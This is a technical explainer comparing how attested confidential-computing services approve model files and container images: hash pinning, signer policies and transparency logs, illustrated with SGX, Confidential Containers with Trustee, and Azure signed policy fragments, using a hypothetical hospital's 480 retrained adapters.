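# Trusted signers or fixed hashes: approving model files loaded into attested AI services

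## How an attested loader decides which model files to accept

An attested AI service runs an AI model on hardware that can prove to an outsider which software the machine started with. Organisations use such services to process confidential data on computers that belong to someone else, usually a cloud company, without letting that company read the data. The proof is strongest for software that was there at the start. Many services, however, go on loading files afterwards: a newly trained model, or a LoRA adapter, which is a small set of extra weights that changes the behaviour of a larger base model. (LoRA stands for low-rank adaptation. Where the base model holds a table of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, an adapter of rank 16 holds two thin tables whose product adjusts it, less than 1% of the size, so one service can keep dozens.)

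The loader is the program that fetches a model file, checks it and puts it into use. Doing this while the service keeps running is called a hot swap. Someone has to decide beforehand which files the loader will accept. They can list the exact files, or they can allow any file endorsed by an approved person or entered in an approved public record. The second option can cover files that do not exist yet. An outsider learns different things about the model in each case.

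### Trusted execution environments and attestation

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area whose memory the machine's operator cannot read. Intel's SGX (Software Guard Extensions) isolates a region, called an enclave, inside an ordinary program. Its newer TDX (Trust Domain Extensions) isolates a whole virtual machine, called a confidential VM. Encryption already protects files on disk and messages in transit, but, as *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (Li, Ma and Yan, 2026) points out, a model has to work on readable prompts and weights. TEEs are meant to protect that data while the model uses it. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists several threats that confidential computing does not stop, including a malicious program image from the model provider, vulnerable inference code, and an application that logs its users' data, so people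 outside the TEE need to know which software is running inside it.

A measurement is a cryptographic hash of software or configuration, a short string that changes completely if one bit of the input changes. An attestation is a hardware-signed statement of a machine's measurements. The verifier is whoever checks the attestation before sending data, and its reference values are the values it has decided in advance to accept.

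The verifier sends the machine a random number. The machine replies with its measurements, that number and the public key of its encrypted connection, all covered by a signature that traces back to the hardware maker. The verifier checks the signature, checks the number to rule out a replay of an old reply, and compares the measurements with its reference values. If they match, it sends its data over the connection that uses that public key. If the verifier is a key broker, a service that releases keys only to machines that pass attestation, it sends the key that decrypts the model.

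*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, the Internet Engineering Task Force's reference description by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, allows the comparison to test whether a value equals a reference value, falls in a range or belongs to a set. The verifier decides how strict to be. Intel's *Strengthen Enclave Trust with Attestation* presents remote attestation as a way to gain confidence that software runs on a fully updated system. Li and colleagues' strict policy rejected the cloud platform they used because it reported its status as "OutOfDate", so for the experiments they wrote a looser policy that accepted this status and kept the other checks.

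### Why a late file is missing from the launch measurement

In TDX, the launch measurement is stored in a register called MRTD. The hypervisor, the host software that runs virtual machines, adds the first pages of memory, typically the machine's firmware, and then finalises the register. After that, nothing can extend it, according to enclaive's *Attestation Report*, a vendor's technical page. Later software is measured in a sequence that Birkholz and colleagues call layered attestation. The firmware hashes the bootloader before starting it, the bootloader hashes the kernel, and the kernel can do the same for an application. This sequence does not cover a model file that the application fetches while running, unless someone adds a step to measure it.

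TDX has a place to do so. Four runtime measurement registers (RTMRs) start at zero, and software inside the machine can extend them at any time:

RTMR_new = SHA384(RTMR_old || measurement)

The two bars mean that the hash function takes the old value and the new measurement joined end to end. The order of entries therefore matters, and software cannot undo an entry. Linux kernel documentation describes files, present since version 6.16, that expose these registers to programs inside the machine. *Intel TDX*, a page by Edgeless Systems, which sells confidential-computing software, notes that AMD's SEV lacks such hardware registers, so the same result takes more work in software.

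Intel's *Runtime Integrity Measurement and Attestation in a Trust Domain* acknowledges that attestation concentrates on launch and boot and leaves "a notable gap" afterwards. To fill it, Intel's engineers adapted Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture, which hashes files before a program reads them. Their version extends a runtime measurement register (RTMR) with the running result, and the machine sends the list of individual hashes along with the attestation. The verifier recomputes the register's value from the list and can trust the list if the two values match.

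Model files are not measured by default. If neither the kernel nor the loader records an adapter, a hot swap does not change the machine's measurements. Birkholz and colleagues warn that a machine's state can change immediately after it produces its evidence, so a verifier that checked a service at 9:00 has no evidence about a file that arrived at 9:05, even if the loader recorded it. The 9:00 check does establish which loader is running, and if that loader's code is public, the verifier can read the rule it will apply to later files.

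### Three acceptance rules

In the pseudocode below, the names in capitals are constants inside the measured image, the software whose hash the attestation reports.

```
load_by_hash(path):                       # hash pinning
    data = read_into_protected_memory(path)
    if sha256(data) not in ALLOWED_HASHES: refuse
    use(data)

load_by_signer(path, signature):          # signer policy
    data = read_into_protected_memory(path)
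    if no key in APPROVED_KEYS verifies signature on sha256(data): refuse
    use(data)

load_by_log(path, proof, tree_head):      # log rule
    data = read_into_protected_memory(path)
    if LOG_KEY does not verify tree_head.signature: refuse
    if root_from(sha256(data), proof) != tree_head.root: refuse
    use(data)
```

With hash pinning, the loader accepts only files whose hashes are on a list fixed in advance. The list is inside the measured image, so changing one hash changes the measurement. The measurement therefore covers the list and, through the hashes, the contents of every file the loader could accept.

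A signer policy accepts any file with a valid signature from an approved key or identity. Under this policy, the measurement covers the loader and the public key but not the individual files, so it stays the same no matter how many files the key holder signs.

Under the log rule, the loader accepts any file that has an entry in a transparency log, an append-only public record whose operator cannot remove or alter entries without leaving evidence. The measurement covers the loader and the log's public key, but again not the model files.

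A loader can add one line to any of the three, `extend(RTMR, sha256(data))`, just before it uses the file. The attestation then reflects both what the loader was willing to accept and what it actually accepted.

All three versions read the file into protected memory once and then use those same bytes. The operator controls the disk, so if a loader hashed the file, closed it and reopened it by name, the operator could substitute another file in between. Li and colleagues built a hash-pinned service with one fixed adapter on real TDX hardware and found that using the verified bytes protected against replacement after the check. They also argue that approval has to cover more than the adapter. A different tokenizer (the component that cuts text into the units a model reads) or a different base model changes what the same adapter does, and a wrong scaling setting can leave the adapter loaded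 but without effect. Over 12 separate boots, their service took 1.0094 times as long as plain inference, and it produced the same output tokens across 400 fixed dialogues. Both the service and plain inference ran on CPUs inside the same confidential VM, so the comparison does not measure the overhead of TDX itself.

### How a log proves that an entry exists

Transparency logs came into wide use for website certificates. A browser trusts a certificate if an approved authority signed it, but an authority that makes a mistake, or that an intruder controls, can sign a certificate that the site's owner never requested. In *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, Laurie, Messeri and Stradling specify logs that would at least let the owner see such a certificate. They note that the mechanism would work for any binary data, and model files are binary data.

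The log keeps its entries in a Merkle tree. It hashes each entry, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash, the root, remains. Any change to an entry would change the root. The operator signs the root together with the number of entries, and this signed pair is called a tree head.

To prove that an entry is in the tree, the operator supplies only the hashes that a checker needs to compute the root and doesn't already have. Laurie and colleagues give an example tree with seven entries, d0 to d6. The hashes of the first four entries are a, b, c and d. The hash of a and b is g, the hash of c and d is h, the hash of g and h is k, and l is the combined hash of the remaining three entries. The inclusion proof for entry d3 is the list c, g, l. The checker hashes d3 to get d, combines d with c to get h, combines h with g to get k, combines k with l to get the root,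 and compares the result with the signed root. A false entry could pass only through a collision in the hash function.

The list gains one hash each time the log doubles in size, because doubling adds a level to the tree. A log of a million entries (about 2^20) needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes if each hash is 32 bytes.

A consistency proof shows that a newer tree contains the older one unchanged. Between a tree of three entries and a tree of seven, the proof has four hashes: g for the first two entries together, c and d for the third and fourth, and l for the last three together. The checker combines g and c, which must give the old root, then combines all four hashes, which must give the new root. If the operator had altered any of the first three entries, at least one result would not match. The number of hashes is at most the base-2 logarithm of the number of entries, rounded up, plus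 one, so a million entries need at most 21. A loader that keeps no earlier tree heads when it restarts cannot run this check, so it has to be done by outsiders who keep them.

These proofs don't stop a misbehaving log from showing different clients different versions of itself, each internally consistent. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this and therefore tell users to treat each log as a trusted third party. transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* treats checking that everyone sees the same entries as a separate task, and existing software lets independent witnesses do this by comparing what a log shows them.

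An inclusion proof establishes that a file's hash is in a public log, but not that the file is any good or that the person named in the entry really released it. "Lies can also be recorded in logs," transparency.dev warns, and it compares an unwatched log to a shop's security cameras with nobody at the screens. Someone has to check the entries, and who can do that depends on the kind of entry. Anyone can check the firmware of USBArmory, a small security device, by rebuilding it from its published source and comparing hashes. In a log of signatures, only the owner of the signing identity can tell which signatures are genuine. An adapter is probably closer to the second case, since its training data is often private and an outsider could not repeat the training. Whoever checks the log has to download every entry, because a log cannot prove that search results are complete.

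### Two identities for one program in Intel SGX

Intel built the choice between contents and signer into SGX, but for programs rather than model files. *Innovative Technology for CPU Based Attestation and Sealing* (Anati, Gueron and colleagues, 2013) describes two registers that the processor fills while it sets up an enclave. MRENCLAVE holds a SHA-256 hash of a log of the enclave's construction, which records each memory page's contents, position and security flags. The processor stops updating this register once initialisation ends. MRSIGNER holds a hash of the enclave signer's public key, so all enclaves from one signer share the same value.

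The enclave's author ships the program with a signed certificate that contains the expected MRENCLAVE value and the author's public key. The processor checks the signature with that key, compares the expected value with the one it has just computed, and starts the enclave only if they match. Intel notes in the August 2023 edition of its SGX developer guide that anyone can modify an enclave and sign the result with their own key. The altered enclave starts normally, but its MRSIGNER register holds a different value, so a verifier can detect the change by checking that register against the signer it expects.

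The signer's identity comes with a product ID and a security version number. The product ID distinguishes programs signed with the same key. The security version number rises when the author improves the program's security, but Intel tells authors not to raise it for ordinary bug fixes, so several releases can share one number. The guide gives verifiers two example policies: trust one specific version by its measurement, or trust every enclave with a given product ID from a given author. A verifier that trusts a signer can also require a minimum version. This blocks rollbacks, in which an operator loads an old, validly signed version that its author has since replaced.

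The same choice arises when an enclave encrypts data for storage. If it ties the encryption key to MRENCLAVE, only that exact program can read the data, so an upgraded version cannot. If it ties the key to MRSIGNER, later versions can read what earlier ones stored, and the version number stops older versions from reading data that newer ones wrote. Using MRSIGNER is convenient for the author but relies on the signing key staying secret. Intel warns that an attacker who steals that key can write a malicious enclave that attests as one of the author's own.

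SGX can also report data that an enclave loads after it starts. Each attestation has a user-data field where the enclave can put a hash of that data. A loader inside an enclave could use this field for a hash of the list of adapters now in memory. The attestation would show that this enclave supplied the hash, but the verifier would have to trust the enclave's code to report the list accurately.

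### A hospital with 480 signed adapters

A hypothetical hospital rents confidential VMs from a cloud company. It runs one fixed base model and 40 adapters, one for each department's paperwork. It retrains every adapter monthly and signs each result. Laptops on the wards are the verifiers. After a year, the hospital has signed 40 × 12 = 480 adapter files. All of the signatures are valid, but only 40 of the files are current.

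| Rule in the loader | What the measurement covers | Adapter files the loader accepts after a year | Changes of reference value caused by retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash pinning | Loader and 40 hashes | 40 | 12 to 480 a year |
| Signer policy | Loader and the hospital's public key | 480 | None |
| Log rule | Loader and the log's public key | Every file in the log, including all 480 | None |

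Under hash pinning, a laptop can verify that the service will load only these 40 files, but it needs a new reference value for every new list. That means 12 new values a year if the hospital releases all its adapters on the same day each month, and up to 480 if each department has its own day. If the list is in the launch image, each change also requires a new image and a restart of the machines, though the loader can still swap freely among the 40 files. The hospital could avoid the restarts by sending the list after launch and having the loader record its hash in an RTMR, but the laptops would need new values just as often.

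Reference values do not expire by themselves. While the hospital replaces its machines, the laptops have to accept both the old list and the new one, and someone has to delete the old value afterwards. If nobody deletes old values, a laptop with 12 monthly values will accept a machine running any month's list, and together those machines can serve all 480 files. It helps to keep the values in one key broker instead of on several hundred laptops.

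Under the signer policy, the laptops need no update all year, but they can verify only that the hospital once signed the loaded files. Suppose the March radiology adapter sometimes dropped the word "no" from "no fracture", and the hospital fixed this in April. In December, the cloud company could give the loader the March file, either maliciously or by restoring the wrong backup. Its signature would still be valid, and the launch measurement would be the same as with the corrected file.

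A security version number like SGX's would help here, if the signature covered it. The hospital raises radiology's number from 1 to 2 with the April fix, and a loader that requires at least 2 rejects the files from January to March and accepts the nine from April on. Eight of those nine are out of date, but the hospital has no safety objection to them, so accepting them fits Intel's intended use of the number. The signature should also cover the department's name, which would serve the same purpose as SGX's product ID. Otherwise the loader would accept the obstetrics adapter in place of radiology's. Hash pinning has the same weakness if its list contains only hashes, without names.

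With the log rule, the laptops again need no update, and the March file still loads because old entries keep their valid proofs for as long as the log exists. If anyone may submit entries, the rule is even looser than a signer policy, since anyone could get a file accepted. Certificate logs deal with the same problem by admitting only certificates that lead back to an approved authority. The hospital would want a log that takes only its own signed files, or a loader that also checks the signature. The log would then give the hospital a public, numbered record, which a signature policy alone would not. If entry 481 appears on a day when no department released anything, security staff can see that someone else has used the key and begin revocation, the withdrawal of approval from a file, a version or a key.

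Finally, suppose the loader records each adapter's hash in an RTMR as it loads it. The register's value depends on the loading order, and 40 adapters can be loaded in about 8 × 10^47 different orders, so no laptop could store a reference value for each one. Instead, the laptop would check the list of recorded hashes by recomputing the register from it, then look up each hash in a table of current files. That table changes as often as the pinned list did, up to 480 times a year. The list also keeps every hash recorded since the machine started. In December, a machine that has run since January and swapped in every release has 480 hashes on its list, and unless the loader also records removals, the list does not show which 40 are in use.

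## Confidential Containers: accepting any image signed by an approved key

Confidential Containers is an open-source project that runs ordinary software containers inside confidential VMs. A container image packages a program with the files it needs, and a registry is a server that stores images for download. The hospital from the earlier example could package its inference server as an image, upload it to a registry and have the cloud company start it. Software inside the confidential VM then acts as the loader and can apply a signer policy to the image.

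Confidential Containers builds on Kubernetes, which many cloud companies use to decide which machine runs which container. Kubernetes groups containers that run together into a pod, and another project, Kata Containers, runs each pod in its own small VM. Confidential Containers makes that VM confidential. A program inside the VM, the Kata agent, receives requests from the host, such as to create a container or run a command in one. The cloud company controls the host, so any of these requests could be hostile.

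Trustee, a key broker, does the verifying. NVIDIA's documentation page *Attestation* describes Trustee as three services: one receives requests and releases resources, one checks the hardware evidence, and one stores the reference values. By default, Trustee refuses any machine that has not presented valid TEE evidence.

### One image pull, step by step

Red Hat added signature checks to version 1.8 of OpenShift sandboxed containers, its commercial product based on the project. Red Hat's *Support signed container images* describes a plan in which the guest image (the system that runs inside the VM) contains one setting that turns the checks on and another that gives a fixed address for the image policy.

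1. The host starts the VM from a generic guest image and passes it a configuration file called initdata. The host also writes the hash of initdata into a hardware register.
2. The Attestation Agent, a program inside the VM, hashes the file it received and compares the result with the register. If they differ, the pod does not start.
3. The host asks the Kata agent to create a container from a named image. The agent checks this request against its own rules, the agent policy.
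4. The guest needs the image policy, so the Attestation Agent sends hardware evidence to Trustee. If the evidence passes and Trustee's rules allow this machine to have the file, Trustee sends the policy. The guest obtains the public key in the same way.
5. The guest downloads the image from the registry, along with the signature, which Sigstore's tools store beside the image.
6. The guest checks the signature with the public key. If it is valid, the container starts. If it is missing or wrong, the guest aborts the launch.

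Red Hat's acceptance tests covered four cases. An unsigned image had to start under a permissive policy and fail under a restrictive one, and under the restrictive policy a signed image had to start with the right key and fail with the wrong one. Because the check runs inside the guest, an intruder in the registry gains little by substituting an image, as kvant's *Who verifies the verifier?* (2026) points out. (kvant is a cloud operator that tested the system with IBM Research.)

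The comparison in step 2 catches only a mismatch between the file and the register, and the cloud company controls both. One of its administrators could edit initdata to name a different Trustee server, write the matching hash into the register and serve an image policy that accepts anything. The VM would then start and run the administrator's image. But the VM's evidence would contain a different initdata hash, and the hospital's own Trustee would have sent it no keys. The laptops on the wards are safe if they check that hash, or if the service can prove its identity only with a key from the hospital's Trustee. In the second case, the hospital has to tell Trustee which hash to expect. Confidential Containers' *Init-Data* describes this check as something Trustee's release rules can include, so an owner can't assume they already do.

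### The image policy file

The policy for the hospital, adapted from the sample in Confidential Containers' *Signed Images*, could look like this:

```
{
  "default": [{"type": "reject"}],
  "transports": {
    "docker": {
      "registry.example/hospital": [
        {
          "type": "sigstoreSigned",
          "keyPath": "kbs:///default/cosign-key/1"
        }
      ]
    }
  }
}
```

The `default` line applies to every image that no other rule matches, and `reject` refuses those images. If this line accepted them, the other rules would provide almost no protection, since an attacker could use another registry. To test unsigned images, Red Hat replaced `reject` with `insecureAcceptAnything`, which lets any image from anywhere run.

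`transports` groups the rules by how an image arrives, and `docker` means a download from a registry. The next line gives the registry path the rule applies to, so the hospital's rule covers only images under `registry.example/hospital`.

The `type` field sets the signature format. `sigstoreSigned` means a signature made with cosign, a signing tool from the Sigstore project. Confidential Containers' early *ccv1 image security design* started with Red Hat's "simple signing" format, which uses OpenPGP keys. It let the policy's owner choose the format in this field.

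`keyPath` is the public key's address in Trustee. It consists of a repository (`default`), a resource type (`cosign-key`) and a tag (`1`). It contains no server name because the guest already has Trustee's location from initdata. The hospital copies its public key file, `cosign.pub`, into the matching folder of Trustee's storage and keeps the private key.

### What the signature covers

An image's manifest is a short document that lists the hashes of the image's file layers and settings. cosign signs a record containing the manifest's hash, called the image digest, and the name of the repository. Changing any file in the image changes a layer hash, and therefore the manifest and the digest, so the signature no longer matches the image.

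That record has no expiry date and the policy above sets no minimum version, so an older signed image still passes, as the March radiology adapter did. The cloud company can start an older image by requesting it explicitly. An intruder in the registry can get the same result by moving the `latest` tag back to that image, because the registry still stores its signature beside it.

OpenShift, Red Hat's version of Kubernetes, has a setting that narrows this somewhat for its own signature policies. Red Hat's *Manage secure signatures with sigstore* describes a default option that requires the tag in the signature to match the requested tag exactly, and a looser option that compares only the repository. With exact matching, an image signed as version 1.0 could not pass as version 1.11, but a host that requests 1.0 by its own tag would still get it.

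The hospital can block old images by creating a new key, signing only the current image with it, and putting the new public key at the same address. All previous releases then fail the signature check, including last month's, which the hospital might want if the new one breaks. The guest checks signatures when it pulls an image, so containers already running are unaffected.

### Which parts reach the attestation

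*Policing a Sandbox*, Magnus Kulke's article on the project's blog, describes the guest system's measurement as stable across many different workloads. Two pods can therefore run different images and report the same launch measurement. Red Hat's *配置信任值、策略和 secret*, the Chinese edition of its guide to reference values, policies and secrets, includes a sample rule set for AMD machines. Its rule for executables compares the launch measurement with an approved list. A verifier that applies only this rule can identify which guest system started but gets no information about the container.

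| Item | Where it is | What the evidence contains |
|---|---|---|
| Guest system, including the Kata agent | Guest image | Launch and boot measurements |
| Initdata | Pod description, which the host can edit | Its hash |
| Address of the image policy | Guest image or initdata | Covered by the hash of whichever holds it |
| Text of the image policy | Trustee, or initdata in kvant's version | Nothing if at Trustee; covered by the initdata hash in kvant's version |
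| Signer's public key at a Trustee address | Trustee | Nothing |
| Digest of the image that ran | Registry | Nothing, unless the agent policy lists it or an event log records it |

At launch, the host writes the initdata hash into a register called MR_CONFIG_ID on Intel TDX and HOSTDATA on AMD SEV-SNP. On machines with a virtual TPM (a software version of the security chip found in many PCs), the Attestation Agent extends the hash into a register called PCR 8 after launch.

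*Implement Kubernetes Pod-Level Remote Attestation for Confidential Workloads on dstack* makes the harsher claim that Confidential Containers attests only the guest system and leaves the container's identity unverified. Developers at Phala, who are building an alternative, wrote the paper. Their description fits a pod whose image policy is stored at Trustee and whose agent policy is permissive, but not one whose initdata lists the permitted image digests, provided that someone checks the initdata hash.

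### Editing the policy at the broker

Suppose the hospital's VM starts at 13:00 and Trustee sends it the policy shown above. At 14:00, someone with permission to change Trustee's files replaces `reject` with `insecureAcceptAnything` and deletes the registry rule. A second VM starts at 15:00 with the same guest system, initdata and policy address, so its measurements match those of the first VM. But the second VM will run an unsigned image from any registry unless the agent policy prevents this.

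An editor could also leave the policy's text alone and replace the public key at `kbs:///default/cosign-key/1`. The policy would then accept images signed with the new private key. Putting the image policy into initdata, as kvant does, protects the text, but if the text refers to a key at Trustee, that key can still be replaced. To prevent that, the owner has to put the key in initdata as well.

How much this matters depends on who runs Trustee. If the hospital does, it controls the rule that protects its own patients' data, and easy editing is useful because the hospital can replace a lost key without putting new reference values on several hundred laptops. If a software company runs both the AI service and Trustee, the hospital's laptops can verify the guest system, but the hospital must still trust the company about which images it accepts.

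kvant runs its Trustee inside IBM's own confidential computing hardware, so that the administrators of the cluster it verifies cannot tamper with it. This deals with an administrator who breaks into the broker. It deals less well with one who has legitimate permission to upload a policy, because uploading policies is an ordinary function of Trustee.

### Whether the policy's digest is enough evidence

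Defenders of this design argue that a verifier doesn't need a record of everything that happened inside the VM. The hardware evidence identifies the guest system, including the Kata agent, and contains a hash of initdata, which includes the agent policy. The agent checks every request against that policy and refuses any that the policy does not permit. A verifier that has read the policy therefore knows the limits of what could have run in the VM.

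Kulke reached this position after comparing it with an event log, which would need an entry for every request the agent received. Starting a web server with one visible container already takes a dozen or more requests, and Kubernetes adds details to them that nobody can predict, such as environment variables that depend on what else is running in the cluster. A policy can fix what matters, such as the image digest, and allow harmless variation. Some TEEs, including AMD's SEV, also lack the registers that such a log needs.

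The hash has to be in hardware because, if the guest kept it only in memory, a malicious container that escaped its confinement could change it and obtain another workload's secrets. Kulke therefore ties the hash to a register, and demonstrates the result with a policy that permits the command `whoami` and refuses `ls`. In that demonstration, Trustee's list of acceptable values for PCR 8 had two entries, so two different initdata files would have passed. A client told only that the machine had passed could not tell which file applied.

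The argument is weak if the policy itself permits too much. kvant warns that `SetPolicyRequest` lets the host replace the agent policy while the VM runs. If the policy measured at launch permits that request, the hash in the evidence may describe rules that are no longer in force. Kulke's sample policy also lets the host read the containers' output through `ReadStreamRequest`, which kvant recommends blocking. An inference server that prints prompts to its output for debugging would then leak them to the cloud company, even if the policy's hash matched. Somebody therefore has to read the policy before approving its hash. Red Hat's *Configure* tells customers not to use the default agent policy in production because it is permissive.

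Measurement identifies the Kata agent, which enforces the policy, but cannot rule out bugs in it. *Measurement and Attestation Schemes for Container Sandboxes* (Kulke, 2025) adds that Kata Containers also develops its interface for other users, so a new type of request could open a hole that existing policies do not cover. It lists long-running work such as language model inference as a separate difficulty, because such work needs continuous measurement to catch later changes. The closing slide calls the policy approach "viable" but "maybe not fully adequate".

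I expect the policy hash will usually be enough to decide whether to release a key, if the policy text is strict and the guest system is up to date.

 

The image signature policy alone does not tell a verifier which image ran. Suppose a patient complains about a summary that the service wrote in June, and the hospital wants to know whether version 1.5 or 1.6 produced it. If initdata contains the image policy, the saved evidence shows that the image had a valid signature from the hospital's key, but versions 1.0 to 1.6 all have one. If the agent policy listed a single inference image by its digest, the same evidence identifies the version, because no other inference image was allowed to run. If it listed two for a gradual changeover, the hospital can only narrow the version to those two.

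An optional event log, described in Confidential Containers' *Runtime Attestation*, can fill this gap. The owner switches it on in initdata. A workload submits an entry, the Attestation Agent extends a hardware register with it (usually RTMR 3 on TDX), and Trustee compares the log with the hardware evidence. A dishonest container could submit another image's digest, so the hospital can rely on an entry only as far as it trusts the images its key has signed. The same local interface also provides attestation tokens. Kulke advises against exposing these tokens to containers because a token can retrieve secrets.

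### Fixing images by digest or by layer

An image reference can name a tag, such as `server:latest`, or a digest, such as `server@sha256:` followed by the hash. A tag can later point to a different image. NVIDIA ran into this problem with Trustee itself. The installation file for version 0.21.0 refers to Trustee's images by the tag `latest`, so it downloads whatever that tag points to at the time. NVIDIA lists exact digests to use instead.

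To protect the hospital, the digest has to be in the agent policy, where the guest compares it with each request to create a container. A digest that is only in the pod description is not enough, because the cloud company's Kubernetes system can rewrite the description before the VM sees it. The genpolicy tool writes agent policies from a pod description. The sample rule in the project's documentation requires only that some storage entry in the request match the approved digest, so a request with one approved entry and one unapproved entry satisfies it. Kulke's version requires every entry to match.

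Edgeless Systems' tool downloads every layer of each image and computes the layer's dm-verity checksum, which lets Linux check each disk block when reading it. The policy contains these checksums and the permitted commands and environment variables, and the policy's hash goes into the same hardware registers that Confidential Containers uses. The guest can then detect a change to a layer after the container has started, which a signature check at download time cannot do.

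Either way, each new image needs a new reference value, just as each new list of pinned adapters did. Google says it offers a signature option in Confidential Space, its confidential container service, to avoid this constant updating. With that option, the data owner's rule holds only the fingerprint of a public key. The key is part of the attestation, so the verifier can see when it changes, unlike a change of the key file at Trustee. Microsoft Azure's signed policy fragments are another attempt to avoid the updates.

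The hospital could also combine the two kinds of rule by requiring its signature on every image and listing the current digest in initdata. This would protect it against both a mistaken digest and an old release, but it would have to resume the monthly updates.

### Red Hat's dependence on the broker

Red Hat shipped signature checks before the open-source project had finished its own version, partly because the feature mattered to its relationship with Microsoft. The checks worked, but Red Hat's *Enhanced support to signed container images* notes that no pod would start unless the customer had created an image policy at Trustee. Red Hat's engineers called the product "heavily dependent on KBS and prone to errors" (KBS is Trustee's key broker service). Red Hat's *[doc] Enhance support for signed container images*, a documentation task for version 1.11, repeats the complaint.

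Refusing to start is the safe response to a missing policy, because if a guest ran any image when it couldn't reach Trustee, the cloud company could bypass the check by cutting the network connection. But this means that even pods that use no secrets need Trustee, so a Trustee outage stops new pods from starting across the whole cluster. Operators may also be tempted to use a policy with `insecureAcceptAnything`, since it is the quickest way to fix a cluster that will not start, and no one could tell from the measurements that it had been left in place.

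Keeping the image policy in initdata removes one of these requests to Trustee. Red Hat has since moved Trustee's address and related settings from an ordinary configuration file into initdata so that the attestation covers them, according to its notes on the change. But Kubernetes limits the size of the field that carries initdata, and Kulke reports that policies for complex pods can exceed that limit.

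### Models packed as container images

If the hospital puts a model's weights inside the image of its inference server, the weights form part of a layer, so the image's signature covers them. Likewise, the signature on the image of a second container in the pod would cover an adapter stored in that image, and the container could pass the adapter to the server through a shared folder. Kulke notes that the host can create, delete and update containers while the pod exists, so the hospital could probably replace the adapter by replacing that container, without restarting the VM. The guest would check the new image's signature, and the launch measurement and initdata hash would stay the same.

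An encrypted image still needs a signature. NVIDIA lists encrypted images among the features that need attestation, because Trustee releases the decryption key, but Confidential Containers warns that encryption only keeps an image secret and doesn't establish who made it or whether someone has altered it.

The guest checks signatures when it pulls a container image. If the inference server downloads an adapter itself, from a storage bucket or a model-sharing site, the image policy does not apply to that file, and the server needs its own signature check for model files. The code for that check is in the signed image, so a verifier who does not know which signed image is running cannot tell whether the server checks adapters.

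## Microsoft Azure: signed policy fragments and minimum versions

On Microsoft Azure, the owner of a confidential container writes a policy that lists every container the VM may run, and the hardware evidence includes a hash of that policy. With only a fixed list, this is hash pinning, and every new container would need a new reference value. But the policy can also name a signer and let the VM accept that signer's additions to the list, called fragments, after the VM has started. The rule about signers is part of the measured policy, so changing it changes the hash, whereas in Confidential Containers the signature rule can sit at the key broker, where an edit leaves the measurements unchanged.

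### A measured list of containers

*Parma* (Johnson, Volos and colleagues, 2023) describes the design behind the confidential version of Azure Container Instances, a service that runs containers without customers having to manage servers. Each group of containers runs in its own small VM, protected by AMD's SEV-SNP. A program inside the VM, the guest agent, receives the host's requests and checks each one against a policy, much as the Kata agent does. Microsoft's *Tutorial* on preparing a deployment calls this a "confidential computing enforcement (CCE) policy".

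Johnson and colleagues rely on the policy to limit what a host can do after the VM has passed attestation and received its secrets. They make the same argument as Kulke does for the agent policy, in the form of an induction. The VM starts in a measured state, and the measured policy must permit every later action.

For each container, the policy lists the hashes of its image layers, its command, and the environment variables and folders it may use. The host downloads the image and attaches each layer to the VM as a disk, and the agent refuses any layer whose dm-verity hash is not in the policy. When the host asks to stack layers into a file system, the agent compares the whole sequence with the sequences in the policy, so the host cannot combine layers from two approved containers into a new one. In benchmarks, the policy checks added less than 1% overhead on top of running under SEV-SNP.

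The drawback is the same as with pinned digests in Confidential Containers. If an image needs a security fix, the owner has to change the policy and then every key release policy, which sets out the evidence a machine must present to get a key from a key service. Johnson and colleagues left a more flexible scheme to future research, although the code Microsoft published in February 2023 already had a data type for fragment rules (pkg.go.dev, *Security Policy*, 2023).

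### The four fields of a fragment rule

Suppose the hospital ships each adapter in its own container image, as it could with Confidential Containers. The policy could contain this rule for radiology, in the format that pkg.go.dev's *securitypolicy* (2024), the manual for a Microsoft policy-writing tool, uses in its sample:

```
fragments := [
    {
        "issuer": "did:web:hospital.example",
        "feed": "registry.example/hospital/radiology",
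        "minimum_svn": 3,
        "includes": ["containers"]
    }
]
```

`issuer` is the signer's identity. The `did:` form is a decentralised identifier, a standard format for identities that can be linked to keys, and here it contains the hospital's web domain. The signing command in Microsoft's *az confcom* takes a private key and its certificate chain.

`feed` names one series of fragments from that issuer. Microsoft says it is typically the image name and also gives the fragment's location in the registry. Both `issuer` and `feed` must match exactly, according to the copy of Microsoft's enforcement code in Docs.rs' *regorus 0.2.0*. A fragment for obstetrics would therefore fail radiology's rule even if the same hospital had signed it.

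`minimum_svn` is the minimum version. Each fragment has its own number, set in a line such as `svn := 7`, and the agent accepts any number at or above the minimum. The manual says authors typically raise the number only for security-relevant changes, as Intel advises for SGX.

`includes` controls which parts of a fragment take effect:

- `containers` adds entries to the list of permitted containers.
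- `external_processes` adds commands that the host may run in the VM itself, outside any container. The example in the manual's sample policy is `bash`, a general command shell.
- `fragments` adds further fragment rules, which can name other signers.
- `namespace` keeps the fragment's code loaded, so that the policy's own rules can call it.

Even a signer with only the `containers` permission has a good deal of freedom, because each container entry sets its own privileges and specifies whether the container's output may leave the VM. The signer could admit a privileged container that prints every prompt to the cloud company's logs. The measured policy still sets the VM-wide options, such as whether the host may dump the state of running programs.

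### Adding a container to a running VM

1. The radiology department retrains its adapter and builds a new image. It writes a fragment that lists the image's layers and settings, and signs it.
2. The host passes the fragment to the running VM in an update request. Microsoft's *package ctrdtaskapi* (2023) specifies the form, a signed document in COSE, a standard format for signed binary messages.
3. After the signature check, the agent loads the fragment's code provisionally and asks the measured policy whether to admit it. In Microsoft's open-source enforcer, this query contains the issuer, the feed and the fragment's package name.
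4. If a rule matches, the agent copies the parts that `includes` permits into its own records. It then discards the fragment's code, unless the rule also includes `namespace`.
5. The host asks to mount the new image's layers. The agent looks for their hashes in the original policy and in its records, finds them in the records, and allows the container to start.

The policy's hash entered the evidence when the VM started, and none of these steps changes it. The hospital's laptops need no update.

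### Offering versions 2, 3 and 7

With the rule above in force, the host offers three radiology fragments, all with valid signatures from the hospital.

| Fragment's version | Result under a minimum of 3 | Policy hash in the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Refused, with the error "fragment svn is below the specified minimum" | Unchanged |
| 3 | Loads | Unchanged |
| 7 | Loads | Unchanged |

When version 7 of a fragment loads after version 3, the enforcement code adds it to the earlier fragments from the same feed. The containers from both versions stay on the permitted list, and the host chooses which to start. The host could also load version 7 first and version 3 afterwards, or never load version 7.

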